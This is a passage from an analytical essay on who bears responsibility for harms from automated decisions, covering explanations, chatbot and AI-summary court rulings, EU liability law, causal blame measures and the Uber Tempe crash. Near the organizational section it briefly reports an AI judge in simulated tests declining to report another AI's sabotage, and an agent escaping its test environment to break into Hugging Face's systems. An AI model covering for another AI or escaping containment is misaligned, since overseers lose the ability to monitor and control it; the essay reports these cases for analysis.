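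This is a problem for the argument that explanations keep employees in control. Baum and colleagues wanted Herbert, the human resources manager, to have an explanation so that others could fairly blame him. An employer could use the same explanation to argue that Herbert knew everything he needed to know. If he had two minutes per applicant and a manager who discouraged him from overruling the system, his position is something like the pilots', and the explanation has made it worse. Cooper and colleagues accuse manufacturers of blaming users in this way for accidents caused by misleading designs, and give Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

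But Elish gives a counterexample, in which a technical explanation cleared the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. When a technician quickly typed a certain wrong sequence of commands, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it had not, so the technician gave another. Investigators traced this to the software, and the press blamed the computer.

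Investigators found a defect in the Therac-25, but the Air France autopilot had done what its designers intended. An explanation that stops there leaves the operator open to blame. The benefits agency's formula also worked as intended, so a caseworker who approved the claimant's score would have reason to worry about being blamed. Elish mentions timing as another difference. The Therac-25 accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when the inquiries had already established fault.

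Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She chose her cases to illustrate her idea, so they show that operators can be blamed for failures they only partly controlled, but not how often this happens. An experiment could vary how much control an employee has and test whether people's judgments of blame change with it. Finding out whether an organization put the employee there to take the blame would require looking at its staffing, training and instructions.

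### A right that becomes a burden

A right to an explanation also gives the affected person work to do. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, the legal scholars Edwards and Veale (2017) compare it with consent to the use of personal data. People are supposed to control their data by agreeing to privacy policies, but in practice they tick a box under terms they haven't read and can't negotiate, and the company gets its permission. Edwards and Veale fear a similar "transparency fallacy", in which the law appears to give people control over algorithms but most people lack the time, money and expertise to use it. They think explanations could be worse than consent in one respect, because even an expert may get nothing meaningful from them.

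Many people don't want an explanation. In the case that established the EU's "right to be forgotten", Mario Costeja González wanted Google to remove a link to an old newspaper page about a debt he had long since repaid. He apparently didn't care why the search engine ranked it so highly. Other harms can't be seen in any one person's case. When the researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 racially associated names, she found that on one website a name associated with Black people was 25 percent more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record. An explanation of why one person saw a particular advertisement would probably not have revealed this.

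Edwards and Veale's argument depends on what people do with explanations, so appeal records are better evidence for it than surveys asking whether people feel informed. CK's years in court partly support the argument. But the case also produced a ruling that applies across the EU, so one person's use of a right can save others some of the work.

They acknowledge that some kind of transparency is "often essential to mount a challenge" against a business, and an explanation may well help to overturn a refusal of credit or welfare. Their follow-up paper, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), gives individual rights "a firm place in the toolbox" but calls for more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf. They object to making the injured person responsible for policing the system, and that objection is much weaker if a regulator polices it too.

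### Readable models and binding law

Lima and colleagues still agree that responsible use of decision-making algorithms requires explainable systems. They prefer models that people can read directly to post-hoc explanations of models that people can't, because designers have to make a model readable while building it, which draws attention to the designers' role. Where post-hoc explanations are necessary, they say designers should test them on the people who will receive them, to make sure the explanations don't create a false sense of control. Explanations might also have to include a statement that the system is not an agent and has no intentions, much as some proposals would require bots to identify themselves.

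Readable models may help less than they hope. The benefits agency's formula is about as readable as a model can be, and the agency can still use it to suggest that the claimant was to blame for the loss. A reader who sees the 0.15 can ask who chose it, but the formula doesn't contain the answer. They also adopt a scheme that would help, in which organizations record who made the relevant decisions and how, from commissioning a system through building and deployment to any later investigation.

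They also want legislation to set out in advance the duties of designers, users and affected people, possibly with joint liability for those who fail in them. They consider voluntary principles inadequate because companies can adopt them to avoid regulation. Cooper and colleagues favor strict liability for a range of harms that many people have helped to produce, with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm paying for it. Since liability would no longer depend on fault, it would matter much less who seemed to be at fault from the explanation. The victim would still have to show that the system harmed her, and legislators would have to decide whether the developer or the deployer was better placed to prevent the harm.

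## The case for judging the organization and its decision process instead

Some lawyers and researchers doubt that the model's reasons matter much, although people who argue over whether explanations clarify responsibility or confuse it tend to agree that they do. The skeptics would start with the benefits agency's decisions to score its claimants, set the threshold at 0.50 and let a computer stop payments without anyone checking, and some would never examine the model.

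Some people who favor judging the organization want it to pay for the harm regardless of why the model produced its output. Others want an explanation, but from the people who chose the model and decided how to use it.

### Why an employer pays for an employee's mistake

Suppose a delivery driver runs a red light on his round and hits a cyclist. The cyclist can sue the driver's employer under vicarious liability. She has to show that he drove carelessly and that he was doing his job at the time. She doesn't have to find out why he missed the light, such as whether he was tired or looking at his phone, because negligence law compares his driving with that of a reasonably careful driver.

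The usual justifications for making the employer pay are that it profits from the deliveries, sets the driver's schedule and can buy insurance. None of these depends on knowing what the driver was thinking. Perhaps courts can likewise hold an organization responsible for harm caused by its use of a model without knowing what went on inside the model.

Intentional discrimination is one exception, because somebody has to establish the reason for the decision. A manager who rejects an applicant because of her race breaks the law, while one who rejects her for lacking a qualification usually doesn't, although the result is the same for her.

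Vicarious liability also requires an employee who did something wrong. No caseworker was involved in stopping the claimant's payments, and the model can't commit a tort because it isn't a legal person. Read strictly, the doctrine would let an organization avoid this liability by using a model instead of employees.

In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. A company that hired people to write summaries would be liable for their errors. A contract that a human agent signs in a company's name binds the company, and a doctor who gives dangerously wrong advice is liable for malpractice. If using AI excused the same mistakes, companies would have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with it even where it did the job worse.

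The point about incentives is the more convincing part, because a company shouldn't be better off for having harmed someone with software, whether or not a model is an agent. In law an agent is normally a person who has agreed to act for someone else, and a model can't agree to anything. But the comparison with employees limits what the victim gets. If an official could lawfully have stopped the claimant's payments on the same suspicion, treating the model like an official gives her no claim.

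### An airline's chatbot and a clinic's

Courts have mostly avoided the problem of the missing employee by treating the software's output as the organization's own conduct. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that people who had already traveled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the same website stating that the reduction could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt bought tickets to Toronto and back and applied within a week, but the airline refused to pay.

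Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he described as "a remarkable submission." He held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

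The airline's argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies are generally responsible for what their representatives tell customers. But Rivers based his decision on Air Canada's own negligence rather than on vicarious liability. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and he needed very little evidence to do so. Air Canada did not tell him what kind of chatbot it was, and nobody explained why it gave the wrong answer. He relied on the contradiction between the chatbot and the web page, and on the airline's failure to explain why customers should have trusted the page more.

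This case's importance is easy to overstate. In an email titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, sent to a legal mailing list a few days after the ruling, Hedley (2024) called the case a low-level decision that analyzed the problem only superficially.

A German court has since examined the problem more thoroughly. Two doctors, who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, run Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments. In April 2025 the chatbot on its website told a user that they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked for their exact title, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine, and then specialists in aesthetic treatments. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and the last two titles don't exist. A consumer association sued.

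The company's defense resembled Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so its answers did not result from any human decision. Nobody could tell whether the answers were caused by the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination of these. A contractor had built the chatbot and, according to the company, trained it only on the company's own texts, which contained no such claim.

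The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this defense on 12 May 2026. It accepted that nobody could trace an individual answer to a human decision, but the company and its contractor had decided to put this chatbot, configured this way, on the website. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated contracts assembled by a software tool as acts of the company behind the tool, even though no human helped assemble them. The judges in Hamm saw no important legal difference between that tool and a chatbot whose workings outsiders can't follow.

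The court found proof of control in what the company did after the complaint. The company had the chatbot switched off, then added a filter to block the German word for a specialist doctor from the answers, and an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained that word. These changes were easy, so the company could have made them before launch. It should also have foreseen that people choosing a cosmetic doctor would ask about qualifications. The court needed to know that the company could change the chatbot's answers, but not what had produced them.

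The court ordered the company to stop making the claims and to pay the association's €260 warning costs. It did not decide whether the result would be the same if a user had provoked a false answer with a leading question. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

### Google's summaries

Search engines are a harder case because they mostly pass on what other people have written. German courts have long held search operators liable for content they link to only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. Google relied on this rule when two Munich publishing companies sued it over AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results.

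Someone who searched for the name of the publishers' online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, got a summary that began "Yes". It accused the business of luring people into subscriptions and often changing its name, and it connected the publishers with unrelated companies. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the first source cited in the summary was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers. The publishers complained to Google by email, and Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address. They complained again through an online form, but a search eight days later still produced a similar summary.

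In a ruling of 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) held that Google's AI summaries were its own statements, rejecting Google's argument that it was only displaying other people's information automatically. The summaries had their own wording and structure and, above all, contained claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. Google had introduced the AI and was the only one with influence over its algorithms. It could also have compared the summaries with their sources, whereas a search engine can't check the truth of every page it lists. Google also argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links, but a newspaper doesn't escape liability for a false headline because readers could have investigated further.

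The judges also considered who else the publishers could have sued. PPC Land reports that the websites Google linked to had never made the false claims, so the publishers would have had no adequate protection if Google was not responsible. The court treated the prospect of harm that nobody answers for as a reason to hold the operator responsible, whereas Matthias thought society might have to accept such harm.

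Google also said that the disputed text had disappeared after a revision by machine learning. The court found this insufficient because nobody could reliably rule out that the claims would return. It threatened fines of up to €250,000 per violation but rejected two of the publishers' complaints, one of them about a statement that appeared in neither summary. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal.

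Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view in LG Berlin II (2026), where a company belonging to a perfume group had complained about AI-generated search content on imitations of its fragrances. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, the Berlin judges thought that users understand such summaries as drawn from other websites, and that the search operator provides only the technical framework. The firm finds this view more realistic, and fears that treating every generated answer as the operator's own would lead companies to suppress too much. The two rulings don't directly conflict, because the Berlin claims concerned trademarks and unfair competition, not reputation, but the judges disagreed about how ordinary users understand a summary.

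Most organizations that use models to make decisions couldn't use Google's argument anyway. When the benefits agency stops someone's payments, nobody thinks it is passing on a third party's decision.

The chatbot and search cases help the claimant less than they seem to. They establish whose statement it was, and in each, a court could see that the statement was false by comparing it with a web page, a doctor's qualifications or the cited sources. A decision to stop payments isn't true or false in that way. Although the claimant is innocent, the agency may have been entitled to suspend payments on suspicion. Whether it acted unlawfully could depend on what the suspicion was based on.

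The remedies were also limited. The courts in Munich and Hamm issued orders to stop making false statements. Compensation for past harm often requires fault, but the rule behind the Munich order does not, according to the German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026).

### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) imposes strict liability mainly on developers. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court had applied it by the start of that month. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage she suffered. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

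Proving a defect in a model might seem to require exactly the kind of explanation that strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary. The directive deals with this in several steps:

1. Once the claimant has made her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, somewhat as in discovery in US lawsuits. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
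2. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because the technology is complex, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both. The claimant must still show that what the court presumes is likely.
4. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive's introductory recitals add that a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult. An opaque model therefore becomes a problem for its developer, who may need to explain it to rebut a presumption. Rivers reasoned similarly about a smaller matter in *Moffatt*. Air Canada produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so he assumed any such evidence would not have helped the airline.

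One defense developers keep is that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may exclude this defense in some circumstances. Where it applies, developers can still make a version of the argument that nobody could have predicted what the model would do.

The directive's bigger limitation for the decisions discussed here is the kind of harm it covers. It provides compensation for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. According to the recitals, purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. A patient could have a claim if a diagnostic system missed her tumor, but the directive doesn't cover the benefits claimant's lost income, April's missed interview or CK's phone contract.

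In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims under national law, which can include claims for discrimination. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. People with such claims still depend largely on national law.

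### Reasons from the organization

Other supporters of judging the organization are less interested in who pays than in how the organization made the decision. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh set out one way to find out. They treat an automated decision as a process that involves people as well as software, starting before the model produces an output and continuing afterward. An explanation of the output covers only a small part of this process.

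They base their approach on administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. A judge reviewing an official's decision asks whether the official had the power to decide, followed a fair procedure and considered the right things. She doesn't try to reconstruct the official's thoughts. She needs records to answer these questions about an automated decision, so Cobbe and her co-authors divide the process into stages and ask what an organization should record at each. Lima and colleagues adopted this scheme.

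The benefits agency's commissioning records would show why it wanted a fraud score and whether anyone considered doing without one. Development records would show where the 0.15 for moving house came from and how often the rule flagged innocent people in tests. Records of the model's use would show who set the threshold and who decided that payments should stop automatically. Later records would show how many claimants complained and whether anyone changed anything as a result. An investigator could learn from these records whether the people in charge knew that innocent claimants would lose their money.

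The scheme's obvious weakness is that the organization keeps the records. It may keep poor ones, or write them with a future investigation in mind. A law can require an organization to record its reasons for choosing a threshold, but it can't ensure that the recorded reasons are the real ones.

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban start from the person harmed. They argue that the United States should give people a right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to regulating whole systems. They base this right on the tradition of due process, which requires the government to give people a fair hearing before or after it takes something from them. They describe several forms the right could take, which differ in how precise the law is and in whether it gives people only a procedure or also grounds for winning.

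A precise procedural rule might give the claimant 30 days to appeal and require an official to reply within 14. A looser standard would entitle her to a fair opportunity to be heard and leave the agency to work out the details. Under either, the agency could read her letter and still confirm the stop. A substantive right would give her grounds on which she could win, such as a rule that moving house is not evidence of fraud.

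She might be able to use such a right even without an explanation of her score. She could appeal by showing her bank statements and arguing that she has no hidden income. If the agency has to justify the decision on the facts of her case, it can't just answer that she scored 0.55. Edwards and Veale's complaint about explanations still applies, since the person harmed has to find the time to appeal. But an appeal obliges somebody at the agency to reconsider the decision, while the agency may be able to meet a duty to explain just by sending a letter.

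*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, an August 2026 paper on AI agents that run scientific computing systems, approaches the organization as an engineering problem. A scientist may decide against loosening a check to make a failed simulation look successful because she could lose her position over it. An AI agent told to get the simulation running has no position to lose. Making the organization liable affects the agent only through how the organization sets it up, so the paper separates the question of who is liable after a failure from the question of what prevents the harmful action.

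It mainly proposes that whatever suggests an action should not be the only thing that approves and audits it. The agent should have only the permissions its task requires, the organization should record each action, and someone should be able to undo it. For the benefits agency, this might mean letting the formula propose a stop but not carry it out. A second model would be a poor substitute for a human reviewer if it had learned from the same data. In Anthropic's simulated tests, an AI judge declined to report another AI's sabotage because it shared the saboteur's objection to the work.

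The paper also discusses an incident from July 2026. During an internal OpenAI test, an agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, and no human had directed each step. The paper objects to saying the model "went rogue", because OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced hacking, made it less likely to refuse such work, and relied on containment that failed. Someone could explain all of the reconstructed actions without mentioning any of these choices.

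### Compensation without an answer

Under strict liability, a victim can win compensation without anybody learning what went wrong. Moffatt got the money, but the ruling doesn't establish why the chatbot invented a refund policy or whether it misled other customers. Aesthetify's filter keeps a particular word out of its chatbot's answers, but nobody had to find out why the chatbot made up qualifications, so it might still make up something else.

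Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that modern AI systems combine human and machine contributions so closely that nobody can reliably separate them. They would replace tort law's search for causes with strict or no-fault schemes that make enterprises pay. For someone who has lost a month's income, quick payment may well be worth more than an accurate history of the model.

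An organization may treat compensation as just another running cost. Suppose the agency's rule wrongly stops payments to 1,000 people and 20 of them claim compensation. The agency can pay the 20, keep the rule and still save money. Liability pressures an organization only to the extent that people notice the harm, trace it to the organization and sue. Schneier estimates that Google's AI summaries produce 16,000 errors a second, although the figure assumes that every search generates a summary. Most of these errors are harmless, but the people harmed by the others may never see them.

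Records could show exactly who set the threshold, and that this person knew the risk, but the claimant might still receive no compensation. If liability depends on fault, good records may also be evidence against the organization that kept them, which gives it a reason to keep bad ones. Strict liability weakens that motive because the organization has to pay whether or not it was at fault. There is therefore a case for combining strict liability, to compensate people, with a separate duty to keep records and answer questions about them.

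Giovanni Vetrugno, an auditor who teaches private law in Milan, bases both on control. Vetrugno (2026) argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a company's board can be accountable for a model's output without understanding it, provided the board was able to control the system. On this view, the directors' ignorance of how the model works excuses very little. A court would ask how they governed it and would need the organization's records to find out.

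### Developer or deployer

One objection is that two organizations are often involved. If a software company wrote the benefits agency's rule and the agency set the threshold, both helped to cause the claimant's loss. A court dividing liability between them may still have to examine the model.

Suppose the software company's manual gives a recent change of address a weight of 0.05, but the company delivered a version that uses 0.15. With the weight in the manual, the claimant would have scored 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.45 and kept her payments. Someone has to look inside the rule to discover the company's mistake. This takes a minute with a formula, but with a large neural network, experts could need weeks to find out whether an update changed how the model treats people who have moved.

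Suppose instead that the weight was correct, but the manual warned customers never to stop payments automatically on scores below 0.60. The explanation of the claimant's score would be the same, but the agency would be at fault for setting its threshold at 0.50. To see this, the court would need the manual and the agency's reasons for ignoring it. Organizational evidence may settle many such disputes, though not all.

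Legislators have left room for both kinds of evidence. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) points out that defendants can still present evidence on causation, on what they could have foreseen and on how far others were at fault. A deployer can therefore still argue that the company that built the model was at fault.

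The best reply to the objection is that the victim need not wait while the companies argue. In Hamm, Aesthetify had to answer for its contractor's work under German unfair competition law, so the consumer association did not have to prove which of them had made the mistake. Similarly, under the Product Liability Directive, when several businesses are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the others. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also count as a manufacturer. The companies then argue about the model among themselves, and they are more likely than the claimant to have the system, the contracts and the money for experts.

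This works only if the party she sues can pay and the law lets her sue it. If the deployer is bankrupt, or is a public agency with legal immunity, she has to pursue the developer and again has to prove what was wrong with the model. The directive's presumptions would help her if she had been physically injured, but they don't apply to a claim for lost benefits.

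## What a model explanation leaves out

Suppose the benefits agency's threshold was originally 0.60, and a caseworker read each file before the agency stopped anyone's payments. The agency then received a savings target it could not meet, so its managers lowered the threshold to 0.50 and ended the caseworker's check. A few months later the claimant scored 0.55 and lost her payments. A caseworker would have seen from her file that she works shifts, that her pay varies from month to month, and that she had reported all of it.

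The formula stayed the same throughout. She scored 0.55 and lost her money, but she would have kept it with the same score before the managers acted. An explanation of the score would be identical in both cases, so it can't account for the different outcomes.

### Four but-for causes

Her payments would have continued if any one of four things had been different:

- Without the irregular income reports, she would have scored 0.25.
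- Without the recent move, she would have scored 0.40.
- With the old threshold of 0.60, her 0.55 would have been too low to stop anything.
- With the caseworker's check, someone would have noticed the mistake.

All four are therefore but-for causes of her loss. Two are facts about her, and the agency's managers chose the other two.

Counterfactual explanations usually mention only facts about her. In the form Wachter and colleagues proposed, they describe changes to certain variables, which in practice are the model's inputs. "Had you not moved, you would have kept your payments" fits this form. "Had we kept our old threshold, you would have kept your payments" is equally true, but a program that searches the inputs for the smallest change that reverses the outcome will never find it, because the threshold isn't an input.

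### Dividing up the decision

Shapley values have the same limitation, but they make it possible to measure what is missing. Earlier they divided up the claimant's score by averaging each input's effect over every possible order of the inputs. They can also divide up the decision if a stopped payment counts as 1 and a continued payment as 0.

If the agency's choices are held fixed, with the threshold at 0.50 and no check, that leaves her irregular income and her move. Neither is enough to stop her payments alone, but together they are, so whichever is added second gets credit for the whole decision. Each comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the credit and the agency gets none.

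Now add the lower threshold and the missing check to the list, with the old arrangement as their baseline. Payments stop only when all four factors are present, so the last one to be switched on always gets the full credit. Four factors have 24 possible orders, and each factor comes last in six of them:

$$\phi_i=\frac{3!\,0!}{4!}=\frac{6}{24}=\frac{1}{4}$$

Adding the agency's two choices to the list of factors raises their share of the decision from zero to half. The claimant, the formula and the method are the same as before.

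The calculation also needs to explain the decision. If someone added the threshold and the check to the list but still explained the score, both would get zero, because neither affects the score.

The figure of one half depends on how someone chose to count the factors, so it shouldn't be read as the agency's share of the fault. Counting the lower threshold and the missing check as a single cost-cutting plan would leave three factors with a third each, and the agency's share would be a third. Adding the decision to give moving house a weight of 0.15 would instead make five factors with a fifth each. An agency that wanted to look less involved could keep shrinking its share by adding true but-for causes, such as the statute that allows it to suspend payments.

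### Why causation can't rank them

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that doesn't shrink in this way. A factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the factor became decisive. A factor that is not a cause at all scores 0. Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each of the six votes was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. If the winner gets all 11, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each scores 1/6.

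Under the but-for test, no single vote caused the 11–0 win, which seems wrong because the votes produced it. *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) finds a similar problem in formal models of argument. In these models, there may be no but-for explanation of why a conclusion stands, but there is always an explanation based on a wider definition of cause.

In the claimant's case, changing any one of the four factors would have changed the outcome, so each has a *k* of 0 and a degree of responsibility of 1. A fifth but-for cause would also score 1, without lowering the others' scores. Chockler and Halpern note that American tort law can work this way too. A defendant's responsibility doesn't fall when someone else's wrongdoing also caused the injury.

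The claimant's move and the managers' decision to abolish the check both score 1 on this measure and one quarter on the other, though hardly anyone would consider the claimant and the managers equally to blame. Chockler and Halpern did not intend the measure to determine blame, and they deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

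Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure, the degree of blame, which takes account of what a person knew. It is the person's average degree of responsibility over all the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In a firing squad of ten marksmen, for example, one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

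This does separate the claimant from the managers. Suppose the managers' tests had shown that one in five of the people newly caught by the lower threshold would be innocent. With the check gone, the threshold would be decisive for each of those innocent people. Given what the managers knew, their degree of blame for wrongly stopping any particular person's payments is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. The claimant's is 0, because she had never heard of the formula and had no reason to think that moving would cost her anything.

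But managers who ran no tests and assumed that the lower threshold would catch only cheats would also get a blame score of 0. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who kills a patient with a drug because he doesn't know its side effects. A lawyer would argue that he should have known them, and that the court should calculate his blame from what a competent doctor knows. Before the formula can produce a number, someone has to decide what managers ought to find out before they remove a safeguard, and whether a manager who was ordered to meet the savings target had enough control to refuse. Both are questions about the managers' duties.

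### A claimant whom the old threshold would also have caught

Another innocent claimant has irregular income, has recently moved and sent her form in late. Her score of 0.65 is above even the old threshold, so lowering it made no difference to her. The missing check still mattered, assuming a caseworker would have noticed this mistake too.

Her late form made no difference either. With the form on time she would have scored 0.55, which is still over the new threshold. If either the late form or the lower threshold had been absent, the other would have become decisive, so each has a *k* of 1 and a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Their Shapley shares are much smaller. The lower threshold tips the decision only when her income, her move and the missing check come before it and the late form comes after it, which happens in 6 of the 120 possible orders.

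| Factor | Score 0.55: Shapley share | Score 0.55: degree of responsibility | Score 0.65: Shapley share | Score 0.65: degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular income | 0.25 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Recent move | 0.25 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Late form | not present | not present | 0.05 | 1/2 |
| Lower threshold | 0.25 | 1 | 0.05 | 1/2 |
| Missing check | 0.25 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |

The lower threshold didn't help cause this woman's loss under the but-for test, but it did under the wider test that Porter and colleagues prefer, because it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that would have stopped her payments even if her form had been on time. Most people would probably agree with the but-for test here and say that the threshold had nothing to do with her loss.

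Lowering the threshold stopped many more people's payments, but an investigator who had only her file might conclude that it did no harm. The agency's other files would show the increase. If, as before, 40 percent of claimants have irregular income, 20 percent have moved and 10 percent sent a late form, and these features occur independently, then out of every 1,000 claimants, 8 have all three features and score 0.65, while 72 have only the first two and score 0.55. Nobody else scores above 0.50. Lowering the threshold therefore raises the number of people whose payments are stopped from 8 to 80.

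The effect of the missing check is harder to assess from a single file. The example assumed that a caseworker would have caught the error, but nobody could know that in a real case. Suppose the agency's old records show that caseworkers used to catch three in ten such errors. Then about 30 of every 100 innocent claimants lost their payments because the agency abolished the check. But each of the 100 would probably have lost her payments anyway, so none could show that she was likely to be one of the 30. A case-by-case inquiry would therefore miss all of this harm, even though the agency certainly caused it.

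### What a counterfactual takes for granted

The explanation "Had you not moved, you would have kept your payments" is true only at the current threshold. Without the move, the claimant would have scored 0.40. If the managers lowered the threshold to 0.35 to meet next year's savings target, she would lose her payments whether or not she had moved.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes several things that people must assume before such explanations are useful. They must assume that the model stays the same over time, that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do, that this change affects nothing else in her life, and that moving in the recommended direction always helps. A borrower who changes jobs to earn more may be refused again because the lender also considered her time in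 the old job and never told her so.

Even choosing which feature to mention requires an assumption, because finding the "smallest" change means deciding how much income is equivalent to a year in the same job. Programs usually calculate this from the spread of the training data. A year might equal $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could give the same applicant different explanations. Barocas and colleagues call this an example of the "framing trap", which is trying to make a system accountable by examining the model alone and ignoring how it interacts with the world around it.

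They also worry that an explanation that picks out whatever is easiest to change could hide that a decision depended mostly on something like race. Similarly, the benefits claimant couldn't have changed the threshold, so an explanation designed to give her useful advice doesn't need to mention it.

US lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, normally up to four. These reasons are supposed to justify the decision more than to give advice, but they have the same gap. The official commentary lets a lender write just "length of residence", without saying whether the applicant's residence was too short or why it counted against her. The sample reasons that Barocas and colleagues quote include insufficient income, bankruptcy and the lack of a credit file. They all describe the applicant or her records rather than anything the lender did, such as raising its minimum score.

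Some of an organization's choices shape an explanation without being disclosed in it. When a lender tells a rejected applicant what would have qualified her for a loan, it has to choose the interest rate of that loan. Barocas and colleagues point out that it could choose the rate that earns it the most. The applicant may not realize that a different change would have qualified her for a cheaper loan.

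### The crash in Tempe

A fatal accident involving one of Uber's self-driving test cars is the best-documented real case in which an organization's choices mattered as much as its software. It is so well documented because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, studied both the software and the company.

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo, was approaching at about 45 miles per hour under computer control. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

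NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the software's behavior to the tenth of a second. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to brake. But the software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then alternated between the two, and then classified her as a bicycle for a while. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she was standing still or traveling along the next lane. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

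That is a good model-level explanation of why the software failed to recognize a pedestrian, but it doesn't explain why the car then failed to brake. Uber's engineers had programmed the system to wait one second after detecting an emergency because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the system would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within a set limit, and by then it couldn't. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact.

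Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

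Uber's staffing and management also helped cause the crash. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two employees per car to one, which let it put more cars on the road. This resembles the benefits agency's decision to abolish its check, although Uber had also given the remaining employee a tablet that made the paperwork easier. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the video, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules in the previous year. The self-driving unit had no safety division. Uber's training prepared operators for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, so the company knew people did this, but its software had no way to anticipate them.

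Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of her time looking down. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. She therefore had more control than the Air France pilots in Elish's account of operators who take the blame for machines. But people are known to be bad at supervising automation that rarely fails, and the NTSB considered her distraction a typical effect of that task. It criticized Uber for not planning for this.

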